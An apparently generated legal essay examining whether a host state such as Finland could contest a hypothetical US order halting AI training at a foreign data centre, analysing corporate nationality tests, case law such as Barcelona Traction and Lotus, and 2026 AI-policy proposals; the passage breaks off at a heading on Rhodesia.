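# Corporate nationality and US orders to foreign subsidiaries: could a host state contest a halt to AI training?

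## A US order to stop AI training at a foreign site

Corporate nationality is the legal tie between a company and a state. It matters because a state has broad authority over its own nationals, even abroad, and much less over foreigners outside its territory. Governments usually treat a company as a national of the state under whose law it was formed. The United States has at times also given orders to foreign companies on the ground that Americans own or control them, and European governments have replied that such orders are unlawful. AI training could reopen this dispute, because American firms now plan very large data centres in other countries.

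Suppose a US company, formed in Delaware and managed from California, is training a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of its day) in a data centre in northern Finland. The training run uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Midway through, the US government decides that the model is too dangerous to finish and issues a binding order to stop the run (a halt order). The Finnish government disagrees. Perhaps its own experts think the risk is small, or it suspects that the US wants the work moved home. Does Finland, as the host state (the state where the site is located), have a legal objection or only a diplomatic one?

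Even if US law authorises the order, that does not settle whether international law permits it, or whether Finnish law, which includes European Union law, lets the people at the site obey it. A US court will apply a clear act of Congress even where the act breaches international law, but the act does not change Finnish law.

### Four ways to own the site

Much turns on who owns the data centre and who is running the job inside it.

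A company is a legal person. It can own property, sign contracts, employ people, sue and go bankrupt in its own name, and its shareholders own its shares but not its assets. Lawyers call this separate legal personality. The classic English authority is *Salomon v Salomon*, which the House of Lords decided in 1896. Aron Salomon, a bootmaker, had turned his business into a company and held all but six of its roughly 20,000 shares. When the company failed, its creditors could not make him pay its debts. Courts usually disregard a company's separate personality only in narrow cases such as fraud.

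A parent company owns or controls another company, called its subsidiary. The subsidiary is a separate legal person with its own board and debts. A branch can look the same from outside, but it has no legal personality of its own. It is the firm's own office abroad, so when a branch manager signs a lease, the firm is the party to it.

The Finnish site could take any of four forms, known from here on by letter.

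| Arrangement | Who owns the machines | Who runs the training job | What the US firm controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Branch | The US firm | The US firm | The whole site |
| B. Wholly owned subsidiary | A Finnish company whose only shareholder is the US firm | The Finnish company | The choice of directors, and through them the site |
| C. Joint venture | A Finnish company in which Finnish investors, public or private, hold the majority | The joint venture | A minority of votes, plus any veto in the shareholders' agreement |
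| D. Rented computing | A Finnish operator with no US owner | The US firm, as a customer | Its own job, under the rental contract |

Finnish law applies at the site in all four cases, since the building, the power supply and the workers are in Finland. The cases differ in whom the US government has to address. In A there is only one company, and it is American. In B the US firm can quickly replace the directors of the Finnish company, but until it does, those directors run a Finnish legal person and owe their duties under Finnish law. In C the US firm may be unable to stop the training run even if it wants to.

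Arrangement D has the least American site of the four, but the training job belongs to a US company, just as it does in A. If the US government orders that company to stop, it is telling an American firm to change its own conduct, and the Finnish operator only loses a customer's workload. The operator's nationality becomes important only if the US government wants something from the operator itself, such as cutting the power or refusing to continue the run for somebody else.

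### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers distinguish two kinds of state authority. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make rules for particular persons or conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance, for example by seizing property or arresting people. American lawyers often add a third kind, the authority of courts to hear a case, which matters less here.

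The difference goes back to the *Lotus* case, decided in 1927 by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. The French steamer *Lotus* had struck a Turkish ship on the high seas in 1926, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when the *Lotus* reached Constantinople. France protested, but the court ruled for Turkey on the casting vote of the court's president. It held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless some rule permits it, and that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to persons and acts outside their borders. Lawyers still accept the first holding, on enforcement. The second, on prescription, has lost support, and most governments and scholars now expect a state to show a recognised link, such as territory or nationality, before it regulates conduct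 abroad.

Under the enforcement rule, US marshals may not enter the Finnish data hall and switch off the machines unless Finland consents. Prescription is the harder issue, because the United States can write a rule covering the site and punish disobedience at home, by fining the US firm in a US court or seizing its assets in California. All the compulsion then takes place in the United States, although the conduct it changes takes place in Finland. A host state contesting a halt order will therefore mostly have to argue that the United States had no authority to make the rule for that company, which is why the company's nationality matters so much.

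No general treaty sets out how far a state may regulate companies abroad. The limits come mainly from customary international law, which binds states without their signing anything. The Statute of the International Court of Justice describes custom as "a general practice accepted as law". States must follow the practice fairly widely and consistently, and they must do so in the belief that the law requires or permits it. The evidence includes statutes, court judgments, diplomatic notes and protests. If other governments object each time one asserts a power, it is hard to argue that they have accepted the practice as law, whereas long silence can count against a state later. Past disputes over American orders to European companies are therefore part of the evidence for what the law is now.

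### Proposals for a power to stop training

The halt order in the Finnish case is hypothetical, but influential people are asking for the US government to have the power to issue one. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In early June 2026, he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the *deployment* of a model if outside assessments found unacceptable risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). That month the administration ordered Anthropic to restrict access to a model, the first such order to an AI company, according to the newsletter *AISN #75*.

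By November Amodei was asking for more, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) outlined a possible US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and a way to pace the most advanced development as a whole. The testing proposal bears on a halt order because it would let government block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as commercial releases if they present an unacceptable risk to the public (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret.

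His scheme would produce orders against particular models, not a general stop, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reads it as close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a run even where no danger was imminent. A host state would probably object most sharply to that power, because an order against a remote danger is harder to defend as an emergency measure.

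Lifland, who works on AI forecasting and policy at the AI Futures Project, supports the power but doubts that anyone can exercise it without contested judgement calls, given how poor the science of risk assessment is. If that is right, Washington and Helsinki could disagree in good faith in the example, because competent experts could assess the same model differently.

The US and the host government could also disagree about what a halt achieves. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei considers that a "very substantial" sacrifice in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities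 by a median of only two or three days if other research continues. A host government could cite that estimate against an order that was costing it a large investment.

Such a law would make little sense if it did not reach foreign sites, since a firm could escape it by training in another country. Parekh notes that Amodei intends his principles for non-US laws as well. If Finland had adopted them, it could stop the run under its own authority, without a conflict between the two countries. Lifland argues that very low risk probably requires international coordination, because the US lead over China is too short for a long slowdown by the US alone.

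All this remains a proposal. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats, whose party takes control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, but a bill would need the president's signature. The industry also disagrees about who should be the enforcer. On the day Amodei published, the leaders of OpenAI called for shared limits on AI capability but gave government no role in imposing them.

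### Washington's objection to foreign data centres

President Donald Trump has objected to foreign sites, starting with one in Finland, for reasons that have little to do with safety. On 14 September 2026 he posted that Google wanted to build a large data centre there because it found American permits too hard to get, that he was "not happy", and that he wanted the company to reconsider, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026). The Finnish newspaper Kaleva, in *Trump: En ole tyytyväinen Googlen miljardi-investointiin Suomeen* (2026), called this a surprising turn for the data centres planned in the north of the country. The next day Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told the news agency AFP that the investment would be good for relations between the two countries, according to Kaleva's *Googlen Suomen-investoinnit ovat hyväksi Suomen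 ja USA:n suhteelle, sanoo Stubb AFP:lle* (2026).

Trump returned to the subject on 20 November, the same week his administration issued new rules on remote access to advanced US chips. He told reporters that American companies that build data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax" and "tremendous penalties", because otherwise China would take all of them. Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, reported that he gave no details of enforcement and had not yet told his own officials. Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) pointed out that he also named no legal authority, and that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta already run data centres overseas. By early December no tax, order or other formal measure appears to have followed.

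*Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) gives a fuller version of Trump's remarks. He first ruled out foreign data centres, then conceded that companies could build them and pay the tax, and also declared that a project in Finland would not go ahead. The tax and the ban are very different threats to a host state. The host state would dislike a tax that the US Treasury collects from a US company at home, but such taxes are familiar. A ban on the project is much closer to a halt order, and if a Finnish subsidiary owns the project, the ban also raises the question of whether that subsidiary is Finnish or American.

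Trump's statement concerned construction, and he said nothing about stopping a training run. But officials in Helsinki who had heard a US president oppose the site in order to keep data centres in the US would have some reason to wonder whether a later order to halt training on safety grounds was really about safety.

### Real sites and their owners

*Google bets $15B on Finland as nation's president explains why* (Curto, 2026) puts Google's investment at $15 billion and reports Stubb's explanation for it, which includes clean energy and cybersecurity. Google has held its older Finnish data centre, at Hamina on the south coast, through a Finnish company, Tuike Finland Oy. If it does the same in the north, the new sites will fall under B. They would be exposed to a halt order only if Google trained frontier models there, rather than mostly serving existing ones to users.

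Two projects that OpenAI announced in 2025 were closer to D. Stargate Norway, planned near Narvik, was to be a 230-megawatt site owned by an equal joint venture between Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, and Nscale, a British data-centre company, with OpenAI as a customer. Those were the terms in July 2025 and they may have changed, but a change of customer at such a site would not necessarily affect its ownership. If the US ordered OpenAI to halt training there, the Norwegian and British owners would still have working machines and a reason to look for another customer.

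Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, was to be much bigger, at one gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Under the May 2025 plan, the Emirati company G42 would build it, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. This arrangement fits none of the four lettered cases neatly. The builder is from the host state, as in D, but the operators are American, so Washington could direct an order to the firms running the machines day to day without claiming any authority over G42.

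## What gives a company its nationality

In arrangement B, a Finnish company owns the data centre and a US firm owns the Finnish company. Lawyers use three tests to decide which country such a company belongs to, and the tests can give different results.

The incorporation test gives a company the nationality of the state under whose law it was formed. Anyone can check that nationality in a commercial register, and it stays the same when the company's shares are sold. Common-law countries such as Britain and the United States generally favour this test.

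Much of continental Europe has preferred the seat test, under which a company belongs to the state where it has its head office or where its directors actually run it. Supporters want to stop founders from picking a lenient foreign law for a business they manage at home. Under the strict form of the test, a company formed in one country and managed from another may not count as a legal person. The EU's Court of Justice has largely removed that risk inside the Union by requiring member states to recognise companies validly formed in another member state.

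Under the control test, a company has the nationality of the people or companies that own or direct it. Control can mean a majority of the shares, the power to appoint directors, or influence over decisions, and different people may hold each of these.

Tests based on incorporation, seat and control can each give a company a different nationality, as they did in the consortium that ran Iran's oil industry from 1954. According to *Separate Opinion of Judge Jessup* (Jessup, 1970), eight oil companies set up two operating companies under Dutch law, which allowed them to have their head offices and boards in Iran. An English holding company owned all the shares. The operating companies were therefore Dutch by incorporation, Iranian by seat and English by control. The result of the control test also depends on how far up the chain of ownership one looks, because the holding company was itself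 owned by British Petroleum (40 per cent), five American companies (40 per cent between them), a Dutch company (14 per cent) and a French one (6 per cent).

Jessup, the American judge on the International Court of Justice, did not think any single test of corporate nationality could serve all purposes. States use different tests for tax, war and treaties, sometimes within the same government, so anyone who calls a company American needs to specify for what purpose.

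### Barcelona Traction

International judges have developed the rules on corporate nationality mostly for diplomatic protection, which is a state's right to bring an international claim when another state injures its national. When the injured party is a company, the judges first have to decide which state's national it is. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970), in which Belgium sued Spain over the ruin of a Canadian company.

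Barcelona Traction was a holding company formed in Toronto in 1911 to build an electricity network in Catalonia. It worked through Canadian and Spanish subsidiaries, and by 1936, when the Spanish Civil War began, the group supplied most of Catalonia's power. Belgium said that Belgians had owned most of the shares since some years after the First World War and still held 88 per cent in 1962. One Belgian company, Sidro, held more than 75 per cent. Spain disputed that these shareholders were Belgian.

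The civil war interrupted interest payments on the company's bonds, and the Spanish authorities later refused the company the foreign currency it needed to resume payments on its sterling bonds. In February 1948 three Spaniards who had recently bought some of the sterling bonds asked a court in Reus to declare the company bankrupt, and the court did so three days later. Court-appointed officials took over the assets and dismissed the senior managers. Trustees then cancelled the subsidiaries' shares held outside Spain, created new ones and auctioned them in 1952 to a newly formed company, Fecsa, which gained complete control of the business in Spain.

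Canada protested for several years and then stopped, apparently because it thought private negotiation would work better. Belgium went to court on behalf of the shareholders. The judges rejected its claim by fifteen votes to one, holding that Belgium had no right to bring it. They did not decide whether Spain had acted unlawfully.

The International Court of Justice reasoned from the company's separate legal personality. An injury to a company may cost its shareholders money, which harms their interests but does not infringe their rights. The Court compared them to creditors, who also lose money when somebody ruins their debtor but cannot claim compensation from the wrongdoer. Spain had acted against the company, so only the company's own state could complain. By the traditional rule, that was the state under whose law it was incorporated and where it had its registered office, in this case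 Canada.

The judges also saw practical problems with letting shareholders' states bring claims. Shares in international companies are widely scattered and change hands often, so a government could face competing claims from many states over a single act. It could settle with the company's state and then face a new claim from the state of a dissatisfied shareholder. Requiring a minimum shareholding would not solve this, since the judges saw no fair basis for allowing a claim for the owner of 90 per cent and refusing one for the owner of 1 per cent. They added that founders who incorporate in a foreign state for tax or other advantages take the risk that its government will not bring a claim on their behalf.

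All of this applies to arrangement B, in which a US firm forms a Finnish company to own its site. The firm has chosen Finnish law for that company. The Court's reasoning did not depend on the fact that non-Belgians owned 12 per cent of the shares, so even sole ownership by an American firm would not make the subsidiary American for diplomatic protection.

### The search for a genuine connection

The obvious objection to the incorporation test is that founders can satisfy it with paperwork alone. In *Nottebohm* (1955), the International Court of Justice refused to let Liechtenstein bring a claim for a man who had hurriedly acquired its citizenship while his home and business were in Guatemala. The court required a genuine connection between the person and the state. Some governments had applied a similar requirement to companies, protecting those formed under their law only if the management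 or a good part of the shareholding was also in the country.

In *Barcelona Traction* the judges declined to require a genuine connection between a company and its state of nationality. They wrote that for companies "no absolute test of the 'genuine connection' has found general acceptance", and they saw no analogy with *Nottebohm*. But they also listed the company's ties to Canada, including its accounts, share registers, many years of board meetings and half a century under Canadian law. Lawyers who want a stricter rule cite that list as a hint that incorporation alone might not suffice.

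The hint is weak support because neither Belgium nor Spain disputed that the company was Canadian. Judges Petrén and Onyeama pointed out in a joint declaration that the Court therefore had no need to discuss genuine connections. Their point also somewhat weakens the sentence rejecting the requirement.

Jessup also voted against Belgium, but he thought the majority had the law wrong. He compared incorporation in a favourable jurisdiction to a ship's flag of convenience and called it a "charter of convenience", which other states could disregard if the company had no real link to the state where it was incorporated. He found little link to Canada, because the important decisions had come from people in Britain, the United States, Belgium and Spain, and rarely if ever from Canada. In his view Canada had no right to protect the company, while Belgium could in principle have protected large Belgian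 shareholders. He voted against Belgium because it had not proved that they were Belgian on the relevant dates. He found the majority's rule irrational in a case like the Iranian consortium, where it would have let only the Dutch government complain of an injury to the operating companies.

Jessup looked beyond a company's registration to the people in charge, which helps Washington's case, but less so when the subsidiary runs a data centre. He counted the place where a company operates among its real links to a state, and thought that operating there probably included employing people and paying taxes. A Finnish subsidiary that owns a site full of running machines therefore has a strong link with Finland, even if every important decision comes from California. Washington could more easily use his argument against a subsidiary that owned nothing but a reserved name.

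### Exceptions for shareholders

The majority held that the shareholders' state may still claim if another state infringes the shareholders' own rights, such as the right to vote at general meetings or to receive a declared dividend. It might also claim if the company no longer exists in law or the company's own state lacks the legal capacity to act for it. Belgium called Barcelona Traction "practically defunct", but the judges rejected that phrase as having no legal precision. Although in receivership, the company still existed, and nothing in law had stopped Canada from continuing to act for it.

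They also mentioned, without ruling on it, a theory that perhaps the foreign shareholders' state should be able to step in when a state injures a company formed under its own law, because otherwise the only government entitled to complain is the one that did the harm. Jessup considered this the most widely accepted exception. It would concern a case where Finland seizes a US-owned Finnish subsidiary and the US wants to object. That is the reverse of a halt order, but it is relevant to how much ownership matters.

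*ELSI* (1989) had facts of that kind. The American firm Raytheon, directly and through another of its companies, owned all of Elettronica Sicula (ELSI), an Italian company with an electronics plant in Palermo. In 1968, when Raytheon was preparing to close the business and sell its assets, the mayor of Palermo requisitioned the plant, and ELSI soon went bankrupt. The United States sued Italy. A five-judge chamber of the Court did not treat *Barcelona Traction* as a bar to the claim, but rejected the claim on the merits by four votes to one. The difference from *Barcelona Traction* was that the US and Italy had a friendship treaty (a bilateral treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation that protects each side's nationals and companies). Signed in 1948, it gave Americans a right to control and manage companies in Italy, so the United States could complain about the treatment of Raytheon without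 arguing that ELSI was American.

Guinea had no treaty of that sort in *Diallo* (2007). Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman, founded two companies under the law of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Zaire expelled him in 1996, after the companies tried to collect large debts from the state and oil firms. Guinea argued that it could protect the companies "by substitution", since their own state was the wrongdoer. The Court found no such rule in customary law. It let Guinea claim only for Diallo's individual rights and his direct rights as a shareholder. It did not decide whether there is a narrower exception where a state compels foreigners to form a local company before doing business there, because it saw no sign that Zaire had compelled Diallo to do so.

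If a treaty gives a company's owners rights of their own, their state can enforce those rights. Without such a treaty, their ownership gives their state very little basis for a claim, even when the government that injured the company also controls it.

### Draft Article 9 and the empty company

The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, tried to deal with companies that exist only on paper. Article 9 of its draft articles on diplomatic protection keeps incorporation as the general rule and adds an exception. Another state replaces the state of incorporation if all of these conditions hold:

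- the people or firms in control of the company are nationals of one or more other states;
- it does no substantial business in the state whose law created it; and
- a single other state is home to both its seat of management and its financial control.

That other state then counts as the state of nationality. If a company is managed from London but financially controlled from New York, the exception does not apply and the company keeps the nationality of its state of incorporation.

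An earlier version would have required the protecting state to show that the company had its registered office there and was incorporated under its law. A speaker in an International Law Commission debate objected that businesses quite often form a company in one state and put its registered office in another. The final text drops the registered office requirement. According to the Commission's commentary, this makes little difference in most cases because most states require companies formed under their law to keep a registered office there, even if that office is a mere fiction.

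Barcelona Traction would have fallen narrowly outside the exception. Belgians held an estimated 88 per cent of its shares, according to a 2003 report for the International Law Commission, and its power business was in Spain. On Jessup's account of where decisions were made, the company would have remained Canadian mainly because its management was spread over several countries. If its owners had run it openly from Brussels, Article 9 might have made it Belgian. The exception therefore goes somewhat further than the Court did in 1970, and it is uncertain whether it reflects existing customary law. The draft articles are not a treaty. The Court adopted their definition of diplomatic protection in *Diallo*, but had no occasion to apply this exception.

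The Finnish subsidiary in arrangement B would remain Finnish despite the exception. The US firm controls it and may well manage and finance it from California, so the answer depends on whether it has substantial business activities in Finland. It does, by any ordinary meaning of the words, because it owns a large industrial site there, buys electricity for it and pays people to run it. A lawyer for Washington could object that a data centre employs few people for its cost, and that this one sells all its computing to its parent and has no Finnish customers, but Article 9 does not require local customers or a large workforce.

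The result changes if a US firm holds the site through a company in a third country, as US firms often do with foreign assets. If a Dutch company owned the Finnish site, had no other business and was managed and financed from California, it would have no substantial activities in the Netherlands, where it was incorporated, and its activities in Finland would not count. Article 9 would then make it American, and Finland could not claim it under either half of the article. A host government that wants the site's owner to be its own national should insist on a company formed under its own law, and should make sure that this company owns the machines and runs the jobs. If the company only holds the land while a Delaware company does the training, its nationality will not help the host government much.

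### Where control does decide

In wartime, courts have decided cases by looking at who controlled a company. The best known is *Daimler v Continental Tyre*, which reached the House of Lords in 1916. Continental Tyre was an English company that sold German tyres. Its German parent and other Germans held all the shares but one, which belonged to the company secretary, a naturalised British subject born in Germany. All the directors lived in Germany. When the company sued Daimler in England for an unpaid bill, Daimler argued that paying it would be trading with the enemy.

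The Lords ruled for Daimler. They agreed that the secretary had no authority to start the lawsuit, which was enough to end it. Lord Parker, joined by several of the others, also explained that an English company can acquire an enemy character if the people who actually control it live in an enemy country or act on instructions from enemies. In his view, the shareholders' nationality did not settle this by itself, but it could help show whose instructions the managers followed.

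*Daimler* has two weaknesses as a precedent for a halt order. First, in Lord Parker's view, Continental Tyre remained an English company and did not become a German one, though it took on an enemy character under the law on trading with the enemy. Second, the case arose from a war. The International Court of Justice treated enemy-property laws as instruments of economic warfare, justified by necessity, and even Jessup, who was more sympathetic to looking beyond a company's place of registration, accepted that control was not an established general test of corporate nationality.

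Investment law supplies a peacetime example. The ICSID Convention of 1965 created a centre at the World Bank where foreign investors can bring arbitration claims against host states. An investor often has to work through a local company, which has the host state's nationality and so could not normally use the centre against that state. Article 25(2)(b) lets such a company count as a national of another member state if the parties have agreed to that "because of foreign control".

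Under the Convention, a local company counts as foreign only if foreigners control it and the host state has agreed to treat it as foreign. In *Vacuum Salt v Ghana* (1994), an arbitration tribunal refused to hear a claim by a Ghanaian company in which a Greek investor held 20 per cent. It ruled that an agreement to arbitrate was not enough when the foreign investor did not in fact control the company. Finland could consent to treat a US-owned Finnish company as American in an arbitration against Finland, but neither the owner nor the US government could force it to do so. Its consent would apply only for the purposes of the Convention, and would let the company sue Finland.

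Tribunals have been reluctant to decide a company's nationality by who controls it when the treaty does not mention control. In *Tokios Tokelės v Ukraine* (2004), Ukrainians owned 99 per cent of a Lithuanian company that brought a claim against Ukraine. Two of the three arbitrators accepted the company as Lithuanian because the investment treaty defined Lithuanian companies by where they were incorporated. The tribunal's president dissented because he thought investment arbitration existed for international disputes and this one was between Ukrainians and their own government. States that share his concern now often write treaty clauses that let them deny benefits to companies that are owned by outsiders and have no substantial business in their home state.

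### What the United States has said about subsidiaries

US friendship treaties signed after the Second World War generally base a company's nationality on where it is incorporated. Under the 1953 treaty with Japan, a company formed under one country's law and within its territory is a company of that country. The US treaty with Finland dates from 1934, and US treaties from that period typically also required a company to have its central office in the country of incorporation.

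The Supreme Court applied the Japanese treaty's definition in *Sumitomo Shoji America v Avagliano* (1982). Female secretaries at a New York company wholly owned by a Japanese trading house complained that their employer kept its executive posts for Japanese men, in breach of American employment law. The company relied on a treaty article that lets companies of either country choose their own executives when they operate in the other. Chief Justice Burger, writing for a unanimous court, held that the article did not cover the subsidiary because it was formed under New York law, which made it an American company and not a Japanese one.

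He found confirmation elsewhere in the treaty, which mentions companies of one country that are controlled by nationals or companies of the other. If control determined nationality, no such company could exist. The US and Japanese governments both read the treaty the same way. The definition also applies in the other direction, so a company that an American firm forms in Tokyo is a company of Japan. A host state could cite this clear statement to hold Washington to its own words.

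*Sumitomo* concerned only one treaty, however, and American practice is otherwise mixed. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (1995) let the American subsidiary of another Japanese firm use its parent's rights under the same article, though it accepted that the subsidiary had none of its own. For visas, a company's nationality depends on who owns it. According to the GAO's *Effect of Sumitomo Shoji America Case on Issuance of E Visas*, a memorandum from the audit office of the US Congress, *Sumitomo* did not affect the special treaty visas for Japanese staff of Japanese-owned companies in the United States. A Japanese-owned company incorporated in New York can therefore count as American when it hires an executive but Japanese for that executive's visa application.

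American diplomats have also considered shareholders when deciding whom to help. Jessup recorded that in 1912 the State Department declined to act for an American company because Americans owned only $100 of its $450,000 in shares. In 1965 the department asserted a right under international law to bring claims for Americans with a substantial interest in a foreign company, though the company still counts as foreign in such a claim.

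### The Finnish site under each test

The table applies the tests to the four arrangements. Arrangement D has two rows because the operator and its customer are separate companies with different nationalities.

| Company | Incorporation test | Seat test | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The US firm, acting through its branch | American | American | American, if Americans hold most of the votes |
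| B. The wholly owned subsidiary | Finnish | Finnish if its managers run it from Finland, American if they run it from California | American |
| C. The joint venture | Finnish | Finnish, if its board and managers are there | Finnish by votes, but open to argument if the US firm has strong vetoes |
| D. The operator | Finnish | Finnish | Finnish |
| D. The US customer | American | American | American, if Americans hold most of the votes |

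Finland has no nationality argument in A, or against the customer in D. The tests conflict in B, where the US can claim the company only on the basis of control or by proving that its real management is in California. The firm has some influence over where that management is. If the Finnish directors hold real meetings in Finland and have the authority to decide what the machines run, the subsidiary is Finnish under both the incorporation test and the seat test. If they sign whatever head office sends them, a court applying a strict seat test could call it American.

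The control test becomes uncertain when ownership is divided, as in Arrangement C. When Switzerland negotiated compensation from Yugoslavia in 1948 for nationalised property, the Swiss government explained that a company could count as Swiss without a Swiss majority if a compact Swiss minority had decisive influence over scattered shareholders (quoted by Jessup). By that reasoning, a US firm with 40 per cent, the only technical staff and a veto over the budget might control the Finnish joint venture. An equal partnership, such as the one planned for Stargate Norway, is even harder to classify because neither the Norwegian nor the British owner would have a majority.

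Governments and judges developed most of these rules to decide who may bring a claim or enjoy a treaty right. It is a separate question whether the same rules limit a state's power to give a company orders.

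## Whether control by US owners gives the United States jurisdiction

Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own nationals wherever they are. Apart from territory, it is the least disputed ground for jurisdiction to prescribe. *The Cuban Democracy Act* (Herd 1994) illustrates it with *Blackmer v United States* (1932), in which the US Supreme Court held that an American living in Paris still had to answer a US subpoena. France also had authority over him because he lived on its territory. Jurisdiction based on nationality often overlaps with jurisdiction based on territory in this way, so one person may have to obey two governments at once.

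The principle covers the American companies in arrangements A and D. European governments could hardly object to it, because the EU's own sanctions bind the foreign branches of EU companies, on what *Reconceiving Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (Li, 2022) reports is the dominant view. Arrangement B is harder because a Finnish company runs the job and its only link with the United States is its owner.

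### Who has to prove a rule

In the *Lotus* case, France and Turkey disagreed about which side has to prove its case when a state's jurisdiction is contested. France said that Turkey needed a rule allowing it to prosecute a French officer for something he did on the high seas, while Turkey said that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The court ruled for Turkey, reasoning that international law comes from the consent of independent states and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed". On that approach, Finland would have to prove a customary rule against regulating foreign companies through their owners, and government practice may be too divided to prove one.

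The *Lotus* passage is a weak basis for a halt order. The judges hardly needed it, because they also treated the Turkish ship as Turkish territory, so the deaths counted as having occurred in Turkey. States later reversed the result for collisions at sea in a 1958 treaty, which allows only the ship's flag state or the officer's own state to prosecute. In the *Arrest Warrant* case of 2002, three judges of the International Court of Justice called the passage "the high water mark of laissez-faire in international relations".

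Most lawyers now start from a list of permitted grounds for jurisdiction. Harvard researchers drew up an influential list for criminal law in 1935, covering territory, nationality, the security of the state and a few crimes that every state may punish. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, adopted much the same approach in its *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, published in 1987. The Restatement is not binding, but American courts and officials have used it widely. The United States would therefore struggle to rely on *Lotus* against Finland when its own leading lawyers expect a state to identify a ground.

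### The American formula

The US claim to jurisdiction over foreign subsidiaries dates from 1942, when, as Li recounts, the Treasury extended its wartime economic controls to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled. The United States later used similar wording in embargoes against China, North Korea, North Vietnam, Cuba and Iran. A 1982 version covered US citizens and residents, anyone actually in the United States, companies formed under US law, and any organisation, "wherever organized or doing business, that is owned or controlled by" any of them.

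This formula is broader than any of the usual control tests of nationality. On a literal reading, a Finn who owned a company in Oulu would bring it under the US rules by visiting New York. The formula also doesn't require the company to be called American, so a US lawyer can argue either that control makes the subsidiary a US national or that control is itself a sufficient link for jurisdiction.

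The best argument for the formula is that owners who control a company have real power over what it does. A firm that owns every share in its Finnish subsidiary can replace the directors, cut the budget or recall the engineers, and the subsidiary's separate legal personality does little to make its decisions independent. If the United States could regulate only companies formed under its own law, a firm facing a halt order in Texas could register a company in Finland and continue the training run there. A host state could require this arrangement, since some countries make foreign investors work through a local company. The American scholar Robert Thompson, whose argument Herd summarises, thought that a host state should not be able to force the parent's home state to give up all regulation of the subsidiary where a clear national interest was involved.

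European governments have looked past a subsidiary's separate legal identity to its parent when this served their interests. In the 1970s the Badger group, owned by ELSI's parent Raytheon, closed its Belgian subsidiary, which did not have enough money to pay the severance that Belgian law required. Belgium argued that limited liability should not apply when a company's decisions were made elsewhere. The American side eventually contributed about $500,000, according to a report by the US lawyer Andreas Lowenfeld in the Institute of International Law's *Yearbook* (1993). But Belgium was seeking money from the parent to protect workers in Belgium, and did not claim authority over what a company did in another country.

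Control is also a matter of degree. The economist Charles Kindleberger, quoted in the same volume, said that a firm can run every part of a business with 25 per cent of the shares, while another may only collect dividends from a company it wholly owns. Under US rules on Iran, a foreign company counts as controlled if US persons hold at least half the equity or a majority of the board seats, or otherwise direct its actions, policies or personnel decisions. The joint venture in arrangement C could meet that definition if the Finnish majority let the US firm run the site. The argument from real power is much weaker in that case, because the Finnish investors could take back control and refuse to stop the training run.

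### From diplomatic protection to regulation

The fullest official statement of the opposing view is the European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations* (1982). The Communities, the forerunner of today's EU, sent it to Washington during the dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline. On nationality, the argument amounts to this:

1. For diplomatic protection, a company has the nationality of the state where it was formed and has its registered office.
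2. The same test decides which state may regulate the company as its national.
3. A subsidiary formed and registered in Europe is therefore not American, and the nationality principle gives the United States no authority over it.

*Barcelona Traction* supports the rule for diplomatic protection. Extending the rule to regulation is less well supported. The European Communities argued for the extension in a single sentence, acknowledging that the judgment concerned diplomatic protection but asserting that it "reflects a general principle of international law". They cited no further authority.

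The International Court of Justice had not gone that far, since it wrote about assigning companies to states "for purposes of diplomatic protection". Belgium had also complained that Spanish courts lacked jurisdiction to bankrupt a Canadian company, but the majority did not rule on that complaint. Judge Fitzmaurice discussed jurisdiction in a separate opinion. He thought that international law set few hard rules but required states to show restraint and to avoid encroaching on a jurisdiction that more properly belonged to another state. His view helps Finland a little, but it does not make the place of incorporation decisive.

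There is also good reason to doubt that regulation needs the same test. The rule on diplomatic protection selects one state so that a wrongdoer does not face several claims for the same injury. Jurisdiction to prescribe is often shared, as it was over the American in Paris. A US lawyer could therefore accept that only Finland may bring a claim for the subsidiary and still argue that both countries may regulate it. Jessup's view that corporate nationality depends on the purpose of the inquiry supports this argument.

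Some of the Court's reasons still apply to regulation. If authority followed share ownership, a company could acquire a new regulator overnight when its shares were sold. A company with owners in several countries could also receive contradictory orders from their governments, much as the judges feared competing claims. An order to a company also intrudes more on the host state than a claim for compensation for a past wrong, because it changes what people do on the state's territory even if the state has done nothing wrong. If ownership is too weak a link for the United States to bring a claim over an injury to a Finnish company, it is hard to see why it should be strong enough for the United States to give that company orders.

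This is an argument by analogy, and the United States could answer that state practice counts for more. In 1985 William Beckett, quoted by Herd, stated the British government's position that ownership or control by a state's nationals does not entitle that state to regulate a company formed elsewhere. American practice is less consistent than the formula suggests.

### The embargo on Rhodesia

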